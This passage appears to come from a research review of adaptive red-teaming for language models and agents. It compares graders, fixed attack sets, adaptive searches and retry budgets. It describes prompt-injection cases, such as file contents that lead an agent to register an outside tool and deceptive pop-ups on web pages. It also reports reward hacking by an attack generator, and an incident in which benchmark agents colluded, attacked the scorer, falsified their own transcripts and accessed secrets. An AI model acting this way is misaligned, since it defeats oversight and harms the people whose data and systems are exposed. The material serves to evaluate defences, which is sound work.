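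In an early experiment in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a generator by reinforcement learning and rewarded it when a detector reported that the target had produced malware. The detector only checked whether the reply contained code, because the same code can be legitimate or malicious depending on who runs it. The generator learned to ask for a script "for security purposes" without saying what the script should do. These requests often earned the reward, but they were too vague to show that the target would write malware.

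In *ATTCK-R*, a single grader both guides the attack and decides whether it succeeded. The system converses with a chat model, and the grader rates each reply as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. The generator uses the rating to plan its next message, and a severe violation ends the attack as a success. Each goal allows up to three attempts of up to eight turns, so the grader can issue up to 24 ratings per goal.

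A wrong rating in the middle of a conversation changes the messages that follow, so another grader might produce a different conversation. Correcting the final verdicts afterwards would not recover the conversation that a better grader would have led to. *ATTCK-R* acknowledges that its estimate of measurement error leaves out this effect. Isolating it would require repeating the search with another grader or having people read whole conversations, and the study leaves both for later.

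In ATTCK-R, grading errors can also spread from one goal to the next. After a successful attack, the system saves the tactics that seemed to work and recommends them for similar goals, so a false success can add a useless tactic. After a failed attack, the system records patterns to avoid, so a missed success could lead it to avoid a tactic that works.

### Hiding the scores

Owiredu-Ashley's generator receives only the target's replies, not the grader's scores. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) rate each reply from 1 to 5 without access to one another's ratings, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them give a 4 or 5.

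The generator can still adapt without seeing scores, because it can learn from the target's refusals. The experiment paired five goals with three targets, for 15 conversations, and four attacks succeeded. Three worked on the first message, before the generator had any feedback. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused the first message but complied with the second, after the generator presented the request differently. Replies alone were enough feedback in that case, but one case is limited evidence. Owiredu-Ashley did not run a version in which the generator saw the scores, so the benefits and drawbacks of hiding them are unknown. The judges still have some influence on the search, because a conversation ends as soon as they agree that the attack has succeeded.

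CART takes the opposite approach and gives its Challenger the scores and the Judge's written reasons. Written reasons help the generator correct weak probes, but they also show it which arguments the Judge accepts, including bad ones.

Hiding the verdicts from the generator removes more useful feedback when the target is an agent. The email assistant's summaries alone would not have shown the generator that its second email had nearly worked. Instead of the verdict, the tester can give the generator the trace, which shows what the assistant did but not how the grader judged it. VeriGrey uses tool-call sequences this way.

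Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues released in 2025, uses a generator called the auditor, which plays the user and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. The auditor adjusts its approach as the conversation develops. A judge model scores the transcript only after the conversation ends, so its errors can't redirect that conversation. However, the auditor controls both the attack and the target's simulated surroundings, and an implausible tool result may reveal to the target that it is being tested.

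### Steering and scoring graders

A compromise is to use two graders. The generator learns from a steering grader, and a separate scoring grader produces the results that the tester reports. The steering grader can explain its verdicts in detail. The scoring grader should use a different method from the steering grader, and the generator should never see its verdicts. For the email assistant, an LLM judge could steer the search by commenting on each trace, and a check of the sent folder could provide the score.

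Padmakumar and colleagues did something close to this in their main experiment. During training, an LLM judge rewarded the generator according to written criteria. The researchers then gave the generator new goals and measured its success with detectors not used in training. On these goals, 29 percent of its attacks succeeded, compared with 21 percent for the same model before training. On the training goals, the rate rose from 34 to 85 percent, but the grader was a larger LLM judge applying the same kind of criteria used in training. The smaller gain on the new goals could come from the change of goals, the change of grader or both.

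The experiment also shows a drawback of keeping the graders apart, which is that they may check for different things. On some new goals, neither the trained nor the untrained model succeeded. The researchers found that their system had altered these goals when it wrote the generator's instructions, so the attacks aimed at something the detectors did not measure. The malware detector also missed code in PowerShell and other languages that it had no rules for. When the scoring grader reports few failures, the target may be safe, or the two graders may count different things as failures.

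A second grader also costs money. Showing it only the failures that the steering grader recorded saves money and removes false alarms, but cannot recover failures that the steering grader missed. To estimate how many were missed, the scoring grader also has to review a random sample of the passes.

A scoring grader also becomes less independent each time the tester acts on its results. A tester who builds 20 generators and keeps the one with the highest score has used the scoring grader to guide the search, even though no generator saw a verdict. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided this for their main result by using a different grader to choose the model. Another of their models reached 38 percent on the new goals, but choosing it for that score would have made the detectors part of the search.

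### CART's experiment with 49 pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of generator and grader affects CART's results. They ran 49 searches, pairing each of seven models as Challenger with each of the seven as Judge. The Target was always Kimi.

The choice of generator accounted for 73.9 percent of the variation in the measured failure rates, and the choice of grader for 5.6 percent. The remaining 20.5 percent was interaction, meaning that some generator-grader pairs recorded more or fewer failures than the two models' separate averages would predict.

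GPT was the strongest generator, with failures recorded in 57.8 percent of its tests on average, compared with 25.8 percent for Grok, the next best. In CART's main experiments, Claude generated the tests and Gemini graded them. That pair recorded failures in 9.7 percent of tests against Kimi. When GPT generated the tests and Gemini still graded them, the rate was 77.0 percent.

The grader's share is only 5.6 percent largely because GPT was so far ahead of the other generators. Without GPT's seven searches, the published rates give about 40 percent for the generator, 22 percent for the grader and 38 percent for their interaction. The grader also made a large difference among GPT's searches.

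| Grader | Same stored prompts and replies | Average with the other six generators | With GPT as generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.1% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| GLM | 5.5% | 22.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT | 4.1% | 24.8% | 51.0% |
| Kimi | 2.8% | 21.8% | 66.0% |
| Grok | 0.0% | 13.6% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek | 0.0% | 18.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini | 4.1% | 19.8% | 77.0% |

If some graders were simply stricter than others, they would record more failures in every column. But GLM recorded the most failures on the stored replies and the second fewest with GPT as generator. Grok and DeepSeek recorded none on the stored replies and around 70 percent with GPT. (The stored set has only 76 cases, so the whole range in that column amounts to about four failures.)

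There are two likely explanations. The graders' feedback may have led GPT to write different probes, or GPT's probes may have produced more borderline replies, on which graders disagree. The tester could tell which is right by having all seven graders score the replies from all seven of GPT's searches. If the graders then gave similar rates for the same search, the difference must have come from their feedback. Zhang and colleagues did such a review only for a search in which Kimi filled every role.

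Each pair ran only once, so the interaction share also includes chance differences between runs. In GPT's searches, no rate moved by more than 1.5 percentage points over the last 60 of 285 cases, but this doesn't show that a second search would reach the same rates. A cumulative average also can't move much that late in a search.

### One model in several roles

When one model fills several roles, the usual worry is self-preference. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that language models used as graders can recognise text they wrote and tend to favour it. In an adversarial test, this bias might lead a model to overlook failures when it grades its own replies, or to record too many when it grades the results of its own attacks.

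CART's experiment shows neither effect overall. The measured failure rate averaged 23.1 percent when the same model generated and graded, compared with 25.3 percent for pairs of different models. Gemini and GLM had their highest rates as generators when they were also the grader, but DeepSeek and Grok had their lowest. Kimi was not lenient in grading its own replies either, since its average as a grader was 28.1 percent, the second highest of the seven. With only one run per pair, some models could have a moderate bias that these averages don't reveal, but the averages are not evidence that sharing a model inflated CART's results.

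Owiredu-Ashley used the same three models as judges and targets, so one judge always rated its own replies. The study recorded which ratings were self-ratings, but 15 conversations were too few to measure a bias in either direction.

Padmakumar and colleagues found an advantage in using the same model as target and judge. They report that the target was "generally more effective" than Qwen3-8B as the judge during training, but they give no figures for the comparison. The two options were identical when Qwen3-8B was the target. The other targets, Gemma and Mixtral, were larger models, so they may have been better judges because of their size. The result also concerns how well the generator learned to attack, not how accurately the target judged its own failures.

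Otterson's study uses a program instead of a model as the grader. One model writes tests for a piece of software. The researcher then inserts small defects into the software, and a critic model writes more tests to catch the defects that the first tests missed. The program runs the tests and records whether they detect each defect. The first model was always Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the critic was either the same model or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

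The first experiment found no measurable advantage for the critic from another provider. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found a very large one, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵, but almost all of it came from a limit on output length that cut off one model's longer replies. Each arm of the experiment also started from a newly written set of tests, and the differences between these sets could easily hide any effect of the critic. On one piece of software, the same model's first set caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 defects in five tries.

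In the second experiment, both critics started from the same set of tests, with five repetitions on each of four pieces of software. The Claude critic caught an average of 78 percent of the remaining defects. The critic from the other provider caught 18 percentage points more (95 percent interval 4 to 35) and cost less than a fifth as much. But a single repetition accounts for much of this difference, and some comes from technical failures in one set-up, including more cut-off replies. Otterson describes the result as comparing two particular set-ups, not as evidence that a different provider is better in general.

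The evidence for using different models is therefore weaker than the evidence for hiding the scoring grader's verdicts. Different models can also be hard to find, because many refuse to write attacks. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85 percent of such requests. *ATTCK-R* found that only the Qwen-3 family consistently agreed to attack. The targets in that study also included Qwen-3 models, so some tests used the same model as attacker and target.

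### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

The agent being tested can also attack the grader, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a fixed benchmark in which agents exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They worked together mostly on ways to cheat the grader.

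The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's public paper and believed the scorer would also inspect their transcripts to see how they obtained each flag. They spent days trying to understand or defeat this check, although METR understands that OpenAI had not put it in place, so the shortcut would have worked. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

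Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts.

METR's investigation did not cover what happened on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also broke into those systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. According to Axios, on July 19 the agents found a recently disclosed vulnerability affecting a machine their testing environment ran on. OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier sign of trouble in May, when agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways.

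The target's access was not properly separated from the grader's, so using different models for the two would not have prevented any of this. Uncertainty about the scorer stopped the agents from using their shortcut, but it also gave them a reason to investigate the scorer. A tester can reduce the risk by keeping the grading code on a machine that the target cannot reach and by recording tool calls outside the target's environment, where the target cannot edit them. An adaptive test also needs to protect its record of earlier probes and verdicts, because a target that could read it would learn what the generator was trying and what the grader counted as a failure.

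## How much more does adaptive testing find than a fixed test set?

In most published comparisons, adaptive tests find far more failures than fixed ones. The gap is largest when the fixed attacks rarely work, and it can almost disappear when they already work most of the time. Testers also usually give the adaptive tests more attempts, and sometimes a description of the defence, which affects the size of the gap.

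### Twelve defences that had looked strong

People who propose a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection usually test it on a published list of attacks, or with a general attack program not adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks chosen to suit each one. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the chosen attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

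Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The attacks included reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a contest with more than 500 participants.

The evolutionary search was the main automated attack on agents. A language model wrote new injections after reading earlier ones, the agent's output, and a score from 1 to 10 assigned by another model. The search made up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a scenario counted as broken once any injection worked. For comparison, Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack template.

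Two of the prompting defences are Spotlighting, which uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for both as a rise in the share of scenarios broken, from as low as 1 percent with the fixed template to above 95 percent with the search, but the rates varied with the agent's model. Each cell below gives the rate for the fixed template, then for the search.

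| Agent's model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defences, is a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured 5 percent, then reached 96 percent with their search. The 1 percent figure for Spotlighting also comes from this model, so it reflects both defences together. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely lowered even the success rate of the fixed attacks.

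The "above 95 percent" summary does not hold for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed template never worked on this model, even without a defence, so it could not measure whether any defence helped. Spotlighting did lower the search's success rate, from 75 to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini.

The search and the human contest had 29 scenarios in common. One search run broke 69 percent of them. The contestants collectively broke all 29, though hundreds of people could have tried a given scenario. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

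Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so grading errors probably do not explain these results. They had reason to check because, in one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so the score did not measure how well the defence worked.

The 12 defences do not represent every approach. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted material, because those designs would block most of the attacks. Those designs also limit what the agent can do. The study shows that weak tests had made many defences look strong, but not that all defences fail.

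### CART compared with replaying its seeds

Zhang and colleagues replayed stored seed prompts unchanged against each target as a baseline for CART, and used the same Gemini judge to grade both the baseline and CART. CART recorded a higher failure rate and a higher average risk score for every target with a baseline, in both text and agent tests. On 760 cases from three harm benchmarks, GLM's failure rate was 15 percentage points higher with CART than under replay. In the 49-pair experiment, Kimi's failure rate was 4.1 percent under replay and 9.7 percent with CART's usual generator and grader. The 4.1 percent is about three failures in 76 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 11 percent.

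The results are more mixed when broken down by ability. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the harm-benchmark tests by the ability each one exercised, and three abilities have scores for every target under both replay and CART. The table gives the average risk score, out of 5, under replay and then under CART.

| Target | Judgement in specialised fields | Following instructions | Proper use of tools |
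|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.53 → 3.07 | 1.41 → 2.85 | 0.31 → 1.19 |
| Gemini | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.17 → 0.06 | 0.07 → 1.60 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
| Grok | 0.35 → 0.99 | 0.39 → 1.22 | 1.08 → 1.15 |
| GLM | 0.30 → 0.56 | 0.45 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 1.17 |
| Kimi | 0.07 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.00 |
| GPT | 0.02 → 1.01 | 0.00 → 0.22 | 0.08 → 0.00 |

Thirteen of the 21 scores rose under CART and eight fell. CART also tested six other abilities that the replayed prompts covered for at most one target. These included some of its highest scores, such as 3.71 for DeepSeek's reasoning and 3.52 for Gemini's consistency across languages. The overall averages are therefore based on different mixes of tests.

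The harm benchmarks mostly check whether a model refuses a harmful request, but CART also tested for other kinds of failure. When it started from the benchmarks' cases, the targets' failure rates were high for hallucination, excessive refusal and false claims about the model's own identity, and among the lowest for direct jailbreaks. The first three kinds of failure are worth finding, but they do not show that the benchmarks had underestimated how often the targets help with harmful requests.

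The gap was largest in the agent tests, where replay found almost no failures. One pair of tests that Zhang and colleagues print in full suggests a reason. The stored prompt states that an unverified server is offering a tool, describes the tool's purpose in incriminating terms and includes a reminder not to use unvetted tools. The agent refused, as almost any agent would. In CART's version, the user asks for a summary of a file, and the file contains an instruction to register an outside tool. The agent registered the tool. A person could have written the second test by hand for a fixed set. If many of the stored agent prompts resemble the first one, part of the gap comes from weak stored prompts rather than from feedback.

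Zhang and colleagues call the gaps descriptive. They give no confidence intervals, did not match the random seeds on the two sides, and had no baseline for some comparisons.

### Larger gains on newer agents

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They used 50 cases from an existing benchmark, RedTeamCUA. In each case, the agent's ordinary task involves reading a forum thread where an attacker has planted a comment. A program then inspected the computer's files, services and permissions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the attacker's goal and finished the user's task.

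SIR's generator builds each comment from a library of written strategies. When an attack fails, a language model reads the trace, identifies why the agent resisted and adds a new strategy to the library, making it available for every later case.

| Agent's model | Benchmark's fixed comment | SIR, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

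These figures are shares of the 50 cases, and all three gains were statistically significant. Gemini 3.5 Flash did about as badly as Opus 4.8 under SIR, though a buyer who saw only the results for the fixed comment would conclude that it had solved the problem.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, compares an attacker's first attempt with a search of up to 15 rounds on the same 21 scenarios. The attacker is a language model that reads the defending agent's reply after each round and changes its approach. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded in the first round in 0 to 1 percent of runs, depending on the defender, and within 15 rounds in 8.3 to 19.0 percent.

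The longer runs also showed where each model was weak. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 percent), but on one scenario they succeeded in 60 percent of runs against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4. Such differences were almost impossible to see in the first round, when success rates were 0 to 1 percent. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

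### A fixed set that already finds most of the weakness

Adaptive testing adds much less when the fixed attacks are good. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 180 attack pages for each of two types of web agent. One sees only screenshots, while the other also receives a list of the buttons and fields on the page. Each attack page shows a pop-up on an ordinary website, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. The pop-up's text looks harmless, and the screenshot doesn't show the dangerous link behind the button.

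The researchers ran each page three times against 10 defences for screenshot agents and 11 for the other type. For the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defence and the defence's responses to earlier attempts. It could revise the pop-up's wording and the page's background for up to 10 rounds. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent took the final harmful step, such as typing into a false sign-in form, before the defence intervened.

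| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Average of 11 defences | Screenshot and page elements | 81.4% | 92.0% |
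| Average of 10 defences | Screenshot only | 78.2% | 91.9% |

In the other 16 of the 21 set-ups, the fixed pages already succeeded in at least 87 percent of runs, and adaptation added no more than about 7 percentage points. A developer who tested one of these defences on the fixed pages would have learned that it did not work, with far less effort than a search takes. Adaptation made a large difference only for defences that had stopped many of the fixed pages.

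The measured success rate also depends on which fixed set the developer uses. WARD-2B, one of the detectors, stopped every attack when tested on pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, which state the malicious request openly. With the same detector, attacks from the new fixed pages succeeded in 87.0 percent of runs against the agent that also sees page elements, and adaptation raised that to 92.0 percent. In this case, a better fixed set made a much larger difference than feedback did, although the two benchmarks also ask the agent to take different harmful actions.

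### Reusing adapted attacks

A tester can save the attacks found by a search and run them unchanged on other agents. In the web-agent study, Zhang and colleagues chose adapted pages that had worked on the original agent in at least two of three runs. They tried these pages, with no further search, on agents built on two other models, Gemma and Muse Glimmer. Average success rates ranged from 84 to 95 percent.

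These rates apply only to pages that had already succeeded once. The paper gives no matching results for the original fixed pages on Gemma and Muse. Since the fixed pages worked so well on the first agent, they might have done nearly as well on the others without adaptation.

SIR provides a better comparison. Xiong and colleagues froze its library of strategies and compared it with the strategies they had started with, on 50 new cases involving a task the library had not been developed on. The success rate rose from 28 to 48 percent against Opus 4.6, from 12 to 20 percent against Opus 4.8 and from 6 to 26 percent against Gemini. Both versions had one attempt per case, so the gain came from what earlier searches had added to the library.

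In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a search to build a large fixed benchmark. Their platform imitates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, and a program checks the state of the service after each attack. An automated attacker refined each attack for up to 10 iterations against one agent, which ran on GPT-5.1 in the example they give. The researchers kept the attacks that worked, selected some of them by hand and replayed those on eight other agent configurations.

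In the 1,998 tasks where a third party planted the attack, success rates ranged from 17.7 percent (OpenClaw with GPT-5.5) to 55.7 percent (Google's agent framework with Gemini 3 Pro). The most vulnerable agent used a different framework and model family from the agent in that example. AgentVigil's templates, by contrast, transferred poorly to other models. DTap's attacks vary where the injection is placed as well as how it is worded, which may help them transfer, but the studies differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

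### Why fixed attacks miss failures

Adaptive testing finds more partly because models have learned to refuse familiar wording. RedTeamCUA's fixed comment uses the same urgent, commanding language in every case, and its success rate was lower on each newer model that Xiong and colleagues tested. AgentDojo's template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while adaptive search succeeded in between 47 and 81 percent of scenarios on the same model.

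Developers can also fit a defence to the known attacks. In the web-agent study, Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate on those pages fell to zero. The retrained detector would therefore have scored perfectly on a fixed set of those attacks. But for the agent that also sees page elements, it flagged 77 percent of harmless pop-ups, up from 1 percent before retraining, apparently because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

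A defence can pass a fixed test for reasons unrelated to the attack. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed web pages came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity. Many of the pages had plain borders, which made them look too simple and set off the check. An attacker who can see the detector's report has a good idea of what to change.

The third reason is that a stored case may lack the context that makes an agent fail. In one of CART's seeds, a model has to review an update to a software plugin that would start sending users' prompts to an outside service, and decide whether to approve it automatically. The model listed the dangers and advised against approval. CART then turned the case into a rushed request for a single row of data, with a claim that the legal department had already agreed. In its row, the model noted the unverified source and the leak of documents, but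 approved the update anyway. It identified the danger in both tests, so the failure depended on the pressure and the format.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave agents DTap's malicious goals as plain requests. Almost all the agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero. This is a weak baseline for judging adaptation, because the attacks in a competent fixed set would also be disguised, but it shows that plain requests reveal little about how an agent behaves in a realistic setting.

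### What the adaptive side gets besides feedback

The adaptive side of these comparisons almost always has more attempts as well as feedback.

| Study | Fixed side | Adaptive side |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | One standard template | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Zhang and colleagues, CART | Stored prompts, unchanged | 1,000 rounds for text models, 3,200 for agents |
| Xiong and colleagues | One standard comment | Up to 10 attempts per case |
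| Jain and colleagues | The attacker's first round | Up to 15 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues, web agents | The original page, in three runs | Up to 10 rounds of search, then three new runs |

Nasr, Xiong and Jain and their colleagues count a scenario, case or run as broken after one success, so the extra attempts directly favour the adaptive side. CART's rate is per test, but its selection rule raises the rate by returning to categories where the target fails. The web-agent study handles the problem best because it scores both sides on three runs of a single page. A page that worked once by luck would probably fail in some of the new runs.

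Some attackers also know how the defence works. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. On Llama, the search succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios without information about this method and in 95 percent with full details of it. The search had feedback in both cases, so the extra 19 points came from knowledge of the defence.

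Repetition alone might explain much of the increase that Jain and colleagues measured, from a success rate of at most 1 percent in the first round to between 8.3 and 19.0 percent over 15 rounds. An attacker that learned nothing between rounds and had an independent 1 percent chance of success in each would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14 percent of the time. Separating the effect of feedback from that of repetition requires a comparison with an attacker that gets the same number of attempts but no feedback.

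## How much of the gain comes from feedback and how much from extra attempts?

Suppose a planted email makes the assistant send the document in 10 percent of runs. If a tester tries the same email five times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The success rate per goal is now about four times as high, even though the tester never changed the email or looked at the results.

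The average success rate on one attempt doesn't determine how much retries add. Suppose an attack works in 10 of 100 scenarios on the first attempt. If it has the same 10 percent chance of working in every scenario, five attempts at each will succeed in about 41 of them. But if it always works in those ten scenarios and never in the other 90, five attempts will still succeed in only ten. Most agents fall between these two cases, so a tester has to run the retries to find out what they add.

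In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies from a chat model to each of 100 harmful prompts. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate on a single attempt, except at the highest settings, but it spread the individual prompts' chances of success over many more values. Two settings can therefore have similar success rates on one attempt but different rates when an attacker keeps the best of many. They liken comparisons under mismatched conditions to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate.

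In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of repeated attempts on an agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent on one attempt and 80 percent when the testers tried each attack 25 times, a gain of 23 percentage points with no adaptation. If every attack had a 57 percent chance of working on each try, nearly all would have worked within 25 tries, so some must have failed almost every time. More tries help little in those cases, and an attacker needs a different email.

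In the same evaluation, new attacks produced a much larger gain. Red teamers developed them on a random part of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent. Repeated tries at the same task cannot explain this gap, because the red teamers had not used the test tasks during development. But CAISI does not report how many attacks the team wrote and discarded. A team that wrote as many without seeing any results might also have produced a strong one.

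A single success in a very large search is almost no evidence of learning. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, there would be about an 85 percent chance of at least one success against a given model. The number of successes is more informative, and it differed sharply between models.

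### Controls at equal budget

A tester can separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts by comparing different ways of using the same budget. The table uses a budget of five emails, with a single attempt as the baseline.

| Arm | What the tester does | What a gain over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | Sends one email once | |
| Replay | Sends the same email five times | Chance variation in the agent |
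| Fresh attempts | Has the generator write five emails without seeing any results | Variation among the emails |
| Adaptive attempts | Lets the generator read each result before it writes the next email | Feedback |

Most comparisons between adaptive and fixed tests include only the first and last rows, so their large gains combine all three effects.

The gain from feedback also depends on the budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. Suppose that each fresh email has a 10 percent chance of success, and that feedback raises this chance by 5 percentage points after every failure. The adaptive and fresh arms are equal on the first attempt, but after five attempts the adaptive arm has succeeded in 68 percent of cases and the fresh arm in 41 percent. After 50 attempts, the fresh arm alone is above 99 percent, so feedback can add almost nothing. If a study reports only one budget, the same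 generator can look very effective or useless depending on which budget was chosen.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 percent at the maximum budget. The attacker was adaptive throughout, so these two figures alone cannot show whether the additional successes came from better attacks or more attempts.

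Attackers given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computing. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared attackers that used an average of 0.6 to about 14 GPU-seconds per attempt. A hundred attempts by the least demanding attacker could therefore use less GPU time than ten by the most demanding. *Divide and Inject* (2026) compared two adaptive attacks on agents after the same number of candidates and found average success rates of 61.4 and 32.8 percent, but the more successful attack also used more computing because it processed much longer texts. Testers should match the amount of computing if they want to know what an attacker with limited resources could achieve, or the number of attempts if they want to know how effective each attempt is.

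### AgentRedBench: one attempt, replay and adaptation

AgentRedBench, the benchmark by Dingeto and Leeney, comes closest to running all four arms on agents. It imitates 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An attacking model receives the service's data format, the user's request and the kind of attack required, then writes a record that the agent will read, such as a customer note or a calendar invitation. After a failed attempt, the attacker also receives the judge's written verdict.

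The attacks exploit gaps in what the user authorised rather than openly telling the agent to ignore its instructions. Some are meant to make the agent repeat the attacker's link in its reply to the user. Others change the recipient of a message the user asked for, or put the attacker's text into a message that goes to the right person.

For 96 scenarios, the researchers compared a single attempt, up to three attempts with the same text, and up to three attempts in which the attacker rewrote the text after each verdict. A scenario counted as broken if any attempt did at least partial harm.

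| Attack | Scenarios | One attempt | Replay, 3 attempts | Adaptive, 3 attempts | Adaptive minus replay (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's link in the reply | 40 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 90.0% | +7.5 (−8 to +22) |
| Attacker's text in a message | 34 | 47.1% | 73.5% | 82.4% | +8.8 (−12 to +29) |
| Changed recipient | 22 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 45.5% | +9.1 (−23 to +36) |
| All | 96 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 77.1% | +8.3 (−4 to +21) |

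Replay added 13.6 percentage points and adaptation another 8.3. Attacks succeeded in 53 scenarios at baseline, 66 with replay and 74 with adaptation, so replay accounts for 13 of the 21 extra scenarios. Adaptation did better than replay for all three kinds of attack, but by only two or three scenarios each, and the interval for its overall gain over replay runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that both retries and adaptation contribute. Adaptation probably helps here, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

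Even the 8.3 points cannot be attributed to feedback alone, because the adaptive arm had new text on each attempt as well as the judge's verdict, and no arm had new text alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the attacker, the target and the judge. The researchers chose the scenarios because Haiku had failed them before, and they ran each arm with only one random seed. When they repeated the comparison with explicit instructions in the planted text, such as a footer disguised as a security notice, the fixed text worked better than before and the advantage of adapting shrank to about 4 points.

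The benchmark's main runs covered eight target models and allowed up to five attempts. Of the 1,017 successful attacks, 64.8 percent worked on the first attempt, before the attacker had any feedback. Successful attacks took an average of between 1.07 attempts, against Gemini 3 Flash, and 2.41, against GPT-5.4. Even good feedback could therefore have helped little against Gemini 3 Flash.

### An audit of feedback-driven test generation

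The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of feedback comes from software testing rather than agent testing. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, August 2026), language models wrote tests for programming-contest problems. Each problem came with programs the contest had accepted and about 20 real submissions it had rejected. A useful test passes the correct programs and catches faulty ones.

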